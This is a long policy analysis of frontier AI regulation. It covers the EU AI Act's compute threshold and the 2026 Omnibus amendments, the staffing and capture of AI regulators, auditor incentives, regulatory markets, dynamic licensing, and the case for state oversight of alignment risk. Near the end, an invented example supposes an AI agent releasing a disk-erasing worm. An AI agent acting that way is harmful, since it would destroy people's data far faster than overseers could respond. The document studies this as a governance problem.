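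The threshold has practical advantages. Developers can estimate training computation before they begin, there are accepted ways to measure it, and data-centre operators may be able to verify it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends using training computation at most as a first filter, because it is a weak indicator of how people will use a model and better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computation can achieve.

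The 10²⁵ threshold has quickly become less selective. In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model known to have passed it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. The total is certainly higher now, though outsiders can only estimate it because many developers don't publish their training computation. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would pass the threshold by the end of 2028.

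A rough calculation shows why so many companies can reach 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental costs about $14 million.

The threshold can also miss important models. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Further training soon turned V3 into R1, which Prabhakar and colleagues cite for its strong reasoning. The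 Commission could designate a model like R1, but it would have to notice the model and make a case for designating it, instead of relying on the presumption.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must consult experts, and the amendment takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. The Commission has no deadline for considering whether an amendment is needed. The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵.

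Raising the EU AI Act's compute threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations would match the laws of California and New York and exclude many models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also make efficient models easier to miss. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to make sure they can replace a measure as well as update its value, as the EPA did for particle pollution. Article 51(3) partly allows this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, but abandoning the presumption based on computation would probably require a new statute.

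A threshold that adjusts automatically could release companies from their duties even though their models had not become any safer. If the law set the threshold at, say, one-hundredth of the largest training run reported so far, one company's enormous run could raise it enough to exempt competitors. A relative threshold identifies the leaders, but a model's ability to help somebody build a weapon doesn't diminish because another model is more capable.

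### Review dates in Europe and California

The Act does set dates for reviewing many of its other rules. Under Article 112, the Commission must consider once a year whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of sensitive areas in which AI systems count as high-risk. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on matters such as whether the list of sensitive areas needs new headings and whether supervision works well. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act and, "where appropriate", propose amendments.

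The Commission can respond to these reviews by adding uses to the high-risk list through a delegated act, if the uses meet the Act's criteria, but only Parliament and the Council can add a ban. As evidence for the reviews, member states must give the Commission information when it asks and report every year on their regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Those reports can recommend changes to the Act. But sandboxes only show how a few systems behave under supervision, and providers will keep most of the data from ordinary use.

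The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but not the reviews, so the reviews will have little experience to draw on. The report due on 2 August 2028 will come only eight months after the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and on the day the duties for AI inside products begin. The broader report in 2029 will have only 20 months of experience with stand-alone systems.

California's SB 53 requires a narrower but more frequent review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still suitable. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues set for thresholds. An annual review suits a threshold that goes out of date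 so quickly, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The Commission can change its own threshold but has no set date for considering a change.

### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, was the first major revision of the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have begun. These were its main changes, apart from those to the AI Office's powers and to monitoring plans:

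| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Machinery law must contain corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028 |
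| Systems in a listed area that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry |
| Sexual images of real people made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. Without standards, a company would have had to guess, for instance, what counted as an adequate level of accuracy. The EU maintains in the preamble that the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

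Before the proposal came out, 127 civil society organisations warned that the Commission's digital package, which included the AI changes, would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but, in a joint opinion in January 2026, worried about delaying the high-risk duties while AI was changing so fast. They also opposed the Commission's plan to abolish the database entry for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. The criticism had some effect, as legislators kept a shorter version of the entry.

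The delay will also have a lasting effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving the date by 16 months therefore adds 16 months of new products to the exempt group. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This makes it hard to accept that the level of protection is unchanged, even if the delay was unavoidable.

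The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's trigger was closer to planned adaptation, because it tied the start of the duties to the problem that had caused the delay. But companies would not have known when they had to comply, and the Commission would have had a lot of control over the timing. Legislators will face the same choice again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

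The Omnibus also made the Act stricter. Legislators added the ban on sexual images, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images of real people. The ban covers general image generators as well as apps designed for the purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The legal requirement can therefore rise as safeguards improve, without another amendment.

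The Omnibus shows that the EU can revise its AI law quickly, but it was only partly a case of planned adaptation. Legislators had evidence that standards and authorities were not ready, but not on whether the high-risk duties protected anyone, because those duties had never applied. A scandal did more than any scheduled review to prompt the new ban.

### Legislation against a doubling time

The Omnibus took about 7.6 months from proposal to adoption, which is fast for EU legislation. On 20 November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly in software. At that pace, time horizons would double about 2.1 times in 7.6 months, so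 a time horizon of five hours when the Commission made a proposal would grow to more than 21 hours by the time the proposal became law.

Delegated acts are faster, but still slow by this measure. Horizons would grow by about 80% during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object, and more than triple if that period were extended to six months. Over the four years between the main reviews under Article 112, they would grow about ten-thousandfold. That last figure is not a forecast, and METR's measure would probably stop being useful long before then.

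Some rules stay sound even when these figures change fourfold in eight months. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, for example, is as sensible for a strong model as for a weak one. Rules that name a quantity, a test or a particular safeguard go out of date fastest, so they belong in codes, guidance or delegated acts where possible. Duties and penalties can stay in the statute. Legislators can also write a rule for the capabilities they expect by the time it takes effect, though they will sometimes guess wrong.

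The comparison also leaves out the time officials need to notice a problem and agree on a remedy before a proposal, and the time companies need to comply after adoption. The Omnibus moved quickly partly because a deadline was approaching and many companies wanted the delay. A law that imposed expensive new duties on the same companies might take much longer.

### What revision costs

*Regulatory Trial and Error* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) argues that agencies should weigh the costs of changing a rule against the benefits. Companies have to interpret the new version, retrain staff and perhaps redesign a product. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. Agencies also worry that a rule will be hard to enforce if everyone expects them to soften it.

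Companies subject to the AI Act had this problem. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies called for a two-year pause. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk duties. A company that had believed him and prepared for August 2026 would have spent money earlier than a competitor that had counted on a delay. Its work wasn't wasted, but the next time the Commission sets a date, more companies may wait to see whether it will keep to it.

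Each review is also another chance to lobby. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups oppose reopening rules because they expect to be at a disadvantage against companies in repeated disputes over the same issue. Frontier developers have the money and staff to take part in every consultation, while a small charity may manage one every few years. Regulators could limit this advantage by paying for independent evidence and having a separate body assess it before anyone proposes a change, as the EPA does. They could also announce changes on fixed dates with reasonable notice, and keep faster procedures for emergencies.

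A procedure that makes rules easy to tighten usually makes them easy to loosen too. This helps when the evidence shows that a rule is useless, and some of the EPA's reviews relaxed limits. But harm from weaker rules may take years to appear, whereas companies notice the savings at once. Legislators could therefore let regulators tighten a rule temporarily at short notice, but require published evidence before they relax one.

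The Omnibus contains a weaker safeguard of this kind. If AI inside a product is already subject to other EU safety law, the Commission may relax some of the Act's duties for it, but only where the other law provides equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt these measures by 2 August 2027, a year before those duties begin. It will have to compare the texts of the two laws, because nobody will yet know how well the Act's duties work in practice.

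## Staff, expertise and independence of the regulator

To revise rules, follow up incident reports and order models off the market, a regulator needs officials who understand frontier AI well enough to argue with its developers. Its capacity has six parts: staff, pay that attracts and keeps them, technical access to models, computing power for tests, legal authority, and independence from companies and politicians. A shortage of one can make the others ineffective. An office with strong legal powers but few engineers can demand more documents than it has time to read, and the EU is closer to this position. The United Kingdom is closer to the opposite one, in which excellent engineers without legal powers can test only what companies choose to show them.

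### The AI Office and its counterparts

Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the same unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

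In the preamble to its July amendments to the AI Act, the European Union acknowledges the shortage and says the Commission should give the AI Office adequate human, financial and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. The preamble sets no staffing number and does not change the normal budget procedure, while the amendments give the office more systems to supervise. The new posts the Commission has advertised are contract positions, which fits poorly with the call for permanent staff.

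The EU AI Office has had trouble hiring, partly because of pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn, though the office has since filled it.

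At least two of the office's staff left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The institute had about 250 staff by August 2025. It now has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power.

The institute's computing power affects what it can find out. In July 2026 it warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails to break into a network after an hour might succeed after a day, but a regulator that could pay for only an hour of testing would report that the agent couldn't do it.

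Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity.

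The American centre, CAISI, has much less money. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre's work would cost, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

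CAISI has had trouble keeping leaders too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, one director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely models perform.

| Body | Funding | How it gets access to models | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its start, according to Transformer | By agreement or, since August 2026, by formal request | Documents, access to models, corrections and withdrawal, with fines for refusal |
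| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, by the AI Security Institute's own figures | By agreement | Nothing |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year, according to ABC News | By agreement | Nothing itself, though its parent, the Commerce Department, forced Fable 5 off the market |

### Closeness to politicians

A regulator can lose its independence to its own government as well as to companies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics are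 right.

Until Congress abolished it in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave the regulation to a new body, the NRC. The AI Office has a milder conflict, because it belongs to a European Commission department that also promotes Europe's digital industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that the commissioners the Office answers to have yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical drawbacks.

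### A staffing estimate

Bank supervision gives a rough idea of how many people close oversight takes. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to work exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank groups. Between three and six American companies now work at the frontier of AI, so staffing their oversight at the same level would take 45 to 120 people. If the AI Office's 36 evaluators did nothing except supervise these companies, each company would get six to 12.

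The gap is wider in practice than in those figures. Other federal agencies also examined the eight bank groups, and the Fed's teams could call on specialists elsewhere in the Fed. The AI Office's evaluators have other work, such as reading answers to the formal requests the office sent to more than 30 providers in August. The evaluators also lack the agreed measures of risk that bank examiners can use.

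Other omissions make the comparison too harsh on the office. The comparison leaves out the compliance unit and the scientific panel, whose outside experts serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The largest banks also have far more employees than specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so supervisors have more to examine there. Evaluators can also automate much of their testing, though automation helps less with judging whether a company's managers take a warning seriously.

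If the Commission fills the posts it expects in 2027, the two units will have about 111 people in total, near the top of the range. But many of them will work on copyright, transparency and other duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 across the two units.

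Recruiting supervisors is harder than funding them. If each supervisor cost €250,000 a year including overheads, 120 would cost €30 million a year, or €5 million for each of six companies. Financial regulators commonly recover such costs through compulsory fees on the firms they supervise. But the recruits would have to be able to follow a frontier developer's research and be willing to work for perhaps a tenth of what the developer would pay them.

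Some evidence suggests that extra attention from supervisors is worth paying for. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time, with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, without lower growth or profits.

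### How supervisors come to serve the supervised

More contact with a company also gives it more influence over its supervisors. In material capture, supervisors favor the company out of self-interest, usually because they hope for a well-paid job there later. In cultural capture, they come to share the company's view of the world through constant contact with its staff and respect for their status, which can happen even if they gain nothing from it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine why it had missed the approaching financial crisis. His report described a culture of deference to banks, and one employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

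Both kinds are a risk in frontier AI. The pay gap makes a later job at a developer very attractive to the regulator's staff, and the few people who understand frontier models often trained or worked together. The AI Security Institute's leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, whose experience there also makes them useful to a government.

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* observes that supervisors can have real power with limited accountability, but often use that power effectively. To guard against capture, Wills would rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years and make them wait several years before joining a company they had supervised. Wills would have supervisors examine the same subject at several companies more often, and have outsiders review their work. Wills also suggests giving several agencies overlapping responsibility,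 moving some on-site work elsewhere, recruiting people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate.

Rotation has some experimental support. In a laboratory game reported in Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), bribery fell when officials kept changing partners. But bribery is a crude form of material capture, and the result is little evidence about deference. Rotation also has a particular drawback in AI. Because there are so few developers, a supervisor who rotates will usually move to overseeing a direct competitor while still knowing the first company's secrets.

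Evidence on cooling-off periods is mixed, because the hope of a future job can make officials more lenient or more aggressive. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had, on the whole, pursued cases more aggressively, and they may have done so to show future employers their skill. A long cooling-off period could also deter the people an AI regulator most needs, since a researcher's skills date quickly. Governments could offer to pay departing supervisors while they waited.

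Some of the best evidence comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), which studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and states with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure. The study found no sign that the prospect of industry jobs caused the leniency. Differences in resources explained part of it, so a regulator that looks captured by industry may only be understaffed.

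Support for cross-company examinations and peer review comes more from practice than from measured results. Bank supervisors made more use of cross-company examinations after the 2008 crisis because they had missed risks that spread from one bank to another. Comparing companies should also expose capture inside the regulator. If three teams each examined how a different developer contained its agents, and one team's report was much milder than the others, the regulator's managers could ask whether that developer had better containment or the team had been too lenient.

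### Auditors the companies choose

A government that can't hire enough experts can rely on outside ones. The main American attempt to do this is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the industry may also get permission to set up its own body for safety and security standards.

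The government plays a small role. The task force that will carry out the Accord has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies kept their promises. It has since set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

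The auditors will also depend on the companies for their fees. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who pays auditors strongly affects how honestly they report. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other teams recheck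 some of their readings. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A public body could do the same for frontier AI, with compulsory contributions from developers. Rechecking would be harder, because a second team can repeat a chimney measurement but may reasonably disagree with the first team about whether a safety test was thorough. There are also few qualified assessors, so many of those available for random assignment would have worked for the company being assessed or a competitor.

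### The Boeing 737 MAX

Delegation goes further than auditing when a company's own employees act for the regulator. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers approve many of their own designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about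 the test but didn't tell the agency.

In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. During development, Boeing had expanded what MCAS could do without updating some of the certification documents. Separate groups within the FAA received information about the software in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what it implied. The panel also saw signs that some of the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA had faced undue pressure.

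The same panel held that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe if the regulator is closely enough involved. That is fair, since the system coincided with a very good safety record for decades. But the FAA began with its own engineers, agreed measures of risk and a long history of investigated accidents, and still lost track of a critical change. An AI regulator would be delegating before it had any of these.

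### Regulators for hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to borrow capacity. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. If the government wanted fewer successful frauds using chatbots, for example, one regulator might require continuous monitoring of conversations, while another might rely on frequent surprise tests. Each would keep its licence only if its approach produced the required results. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

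The scheme differs from letting companies meet a target however they like, because independent specialists, not the companies, develop the methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, calls this separation the scheme's central innovation. The private regulators could also pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for legislation.

Competition between private regulators is risky because a company would like to hire the least demanding one that still has a licence. The government's payments to these regulators can make this worse. *Both eyes open* (2023) used a mathematical model in which companies and private regulators copy the most successful strategies, and first tested a bounty that rewarded regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Companies behaved safely whenever a good regulator was watching, so good regulators caught nobody and earned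 no bounty. Over time the regulators stopped investing in detection, and the companies became unsafe again.

The paper recommends paying private regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe conduct that they should have caught. That corrects the incentive, but the government would need investigators good enough to catch a company that had already fooled a specialist regulator.

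### Licences that work as bets

*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, acknowledges that market pressure could cause private regulators to compete by lowering their standards. To address this, it proposes a licence that changes with the outcomes people experience from a model. The licence relies on a statistical method called testing by betting, in which evidence accumulates like a gambler's winnings.

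A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose the law allows at most one harmful outcome in 100 uses. A company pays a fee for a licence with a starting value of 1, which might represent the number of customers it may serve. The authority samples uses of the model. Each harmless use raises the licence's value by 0.5%, and each harmful one cuts it by 49.5%. For a model exactly at the legal limit, the average change is nil:

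0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

If a model does harm more often than the limit allows, its licence loses value on average, so its developer can't expect to earn back the fee. With one harmful outcome in 1,000 sampled uses, the licence would end up worth about 74 times its starting value. With ten, it would shrink to about 0.15 times its starting value. An officially safe model would therefore gain a market, while a developer that knew its model was over the limit would do better to stay out.

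Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of company sort themselves by choosing differently. The paper's main result is that dynamic licences can produce this separation between models that serve public welfare and models that violate it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) likewise concludes that regulators could build workable mechanisms from testing by betting.

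The betting method suits continuous oversight because the authority can act on new evidence as it arrives. A model at or over the limit has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying its licence by 20, however often officials check the results. An ordinary fixed statistical test can mislead if officials keep checking and stop when they like what they see.

Dynamic licences work only if the authority can see the harm and trace it to the right model, and if the sample is unbiased. They are almost useless against rare catastrophes. If the limit were one catastrophe in a billion uses, even the largest possible bet would need about three billion harmless uses to multiply a licence's value by 20. A single catastrophe would wipe out nearly all of that value, but only after the damage was done. Dynamic licences are therefore better suited to fraud, bad medical advice or faulty code than to the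 dangers that most concern advocates of close supervision.

### Whether the state can keep up

People who doubt that governments can regulate frontier AI directly have plenty of evidence. Reporters whose work Uuk summarises interviewed more than 20 people and concluded that AI has opened one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and technology. Voss, a supporter of the AI Act, complains that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast developments. These sceptics think a government should state its goals, leave the technical work to private specialists, and use liability to make companies pay when they fail. A weak regulator may also do harm by delaying useful products or reassuring the public about tests it didn't understand.

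Private bodies don't create more experts, however. Christoph observes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Audit firms, private regulators and governments would all recruit from it, and developers can outbid any of them. The government would also still have the hard work of choosing the outcomes, accrediting the assessors, rechecking their findings and noticing what they miss. The Gujarat experiment worked because someone rechecked the readings, and the 737 MAX shows how a regulator can fail when it knows too little to ask about what a company leaves out.

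Supporters of supervision add that officials learn the work by doing it. Wills argues that dedicated teams build up knowledge inside a regulator that later improves its rules, as they have in banking. The AI Security Institute grew from nothing to about 250 people in less than two years, which partly supports this view. But it grew as a research body, and some of its scientists might not have joined if the work had been mostly compliance files and legal deadlines.

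The learning argument is a persuasive reason to begin with a full team at one developer. A government could do this in the coming year with the staff it already has, and rely on auditors it assigns to the other developers. The team would make mistakes, and the first company would have good reason to complain that the team was practising on it. After a year or two, the team's members could train the next teams and would be much harder for an auditor to mislead.

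## What managing alignment risk requires of the state

A government has reason to spend years training supervisors only if the risk they supervise will last. The argument that it will last, and that the state has to respond, has five steps:

1. AI systems, the ways people use them and the safeguards around them keep changing.
2. No test settles how a system will behave in future.
3. Evidence that a system is safe therefore expires.
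4. As long as the system stays in use, someone must keep renewing that evidence.
5. Developers' incentives mean that the state can't leave this to them alone.

If all five claims are true, the state needs standing oversight of frontier AI. On alignment, the argument requires only that nobody has solved it yet, not Großmann's stronger view that it can't be solved once and for all. If somebody did solve it, the state would have to reconsider the conclusion.

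### How quickly evidence expires

The first step is clearly true of frontier models, which begin to change before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. The first step is weaker for a narrow system that nobody updates, such as a program that reads one kind of X-ray from one model of scanner.

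The limits of pre-release tests support the second step. A mathematical proof could do better than a test, but only for narrow properties in narrow settings.

The third step is only partly true, because some evidence gets stronger with time. A year of ordinary use with few complaints is better evidence of a chatbot's everyday errors than any test before release could be. But it is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a tool it gets next month, or under an attack nobody has invented yet. A single expiry date for all the evidence would therefore make little sense. A regulator could instead require new evidence when something relevant changes, and more often where a failure would do more harm.

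The fourth step also needs a limit, because renewing evidence costs money. For a program that suggests songs, the cost would exceed any harm that renewal could prevent. For frontier models, the possible harm is large enough to justify the cost. But the fourth step doesn't establish who should renew the evidence, so the case for the state depends on the fifth.

### Developers, insurers and courts

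Developers have their own reasons to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Self-regulation can also lead a developer to accept delays that no law requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

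The same announcement shows how far a company will go by itself. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times links to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how far a company could fall behind by waiting. If a rival kept to that pace while the company made no progress, the rival's time horizon would grow by about 9% relative to the company's during a 14-day wait, and by 46% to 77% during a wait of 60 to 90 days. The actual gap would be smaller because the company could keep working with its older models. But the company bears this disadvantage alone, while most of the people its wait protects will never be its customers.

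Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough and that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also likens Anthropic's invited evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

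Insurers could take over some of the work. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company insured and inspected boilers, so a private firm kept checking their safety for profit. An AI insurer could likewise require regular tests and raise premiums after a near miss. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and frontier AI has hardly any record of large ones. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so thousands of customers could claim at once. And an insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Nuclear power had this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for each American plant, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover to get the industry started.

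Liability is the remaining alternative. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, argues that holding people and companies responsible for the harm their AI does would set a natural pace for development. Biilmann, who runs the software company Netlify, thinks AI is unlikely to go from harmless to exterminating humanity without smaller accidents in between. The incidents of 2026 support him so far, since they caused alarm and lawsuits but no known deaths. Liability can set the pace only if the small accidents come first, someone traces them to the right company, and courts act before the next generation of models arrives. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then models' time horizons had roughly doubled, by METR's estimate.

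The fifth step therefore holds best for catastrophes and for harms spread thinly over many people. It is much weaker for failures that hurt paying customers, who can complain, leave or sue. Even where it holds, it shows only that developers alone are not enough to manage the risk. A government may also want its companies to win a race with China, and regulators lack the staff they would need. So the argument also needs the premise that the state can manage the risk well enough to justify the burden of regulation.

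### The response-time condition

Oversight after release can prevent an irreversible harm only if the people responsible act in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to correct < time to irreversible harm

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same idea in its definition of control: the capacity to notice a serious problem and intervene while this can still change the outcome. The paper draws support from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Even an accurate thermostat won't keep a room at a steady temperature if it responds an hour late.

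The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, a report within 15 days and a response within seven, limit how long the part of the process involving the authority can take. The table applies them to two invented cases. In the first, recruitment software starts rejecting older women unfairly, and their careers suffer lasting damage after about two years. In the second, an AI agent releases a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, which erases the disks of the computers it infects. Its speed is based on the Slammer worm, which infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes in January 2003, though restarting a computer removed Slammer.

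| | Recruitment software | Destructive worm |
|---|---|---|
| Provider detects the problem | 180 days | 5 minutes |
| Provider reports it | Up to 15 days | Up to 15 days |
| Authority responds | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days |
| Provider corrects the fault | 30 days | 1 day |
| Total | Up to 232 days | Up to about 23 days |
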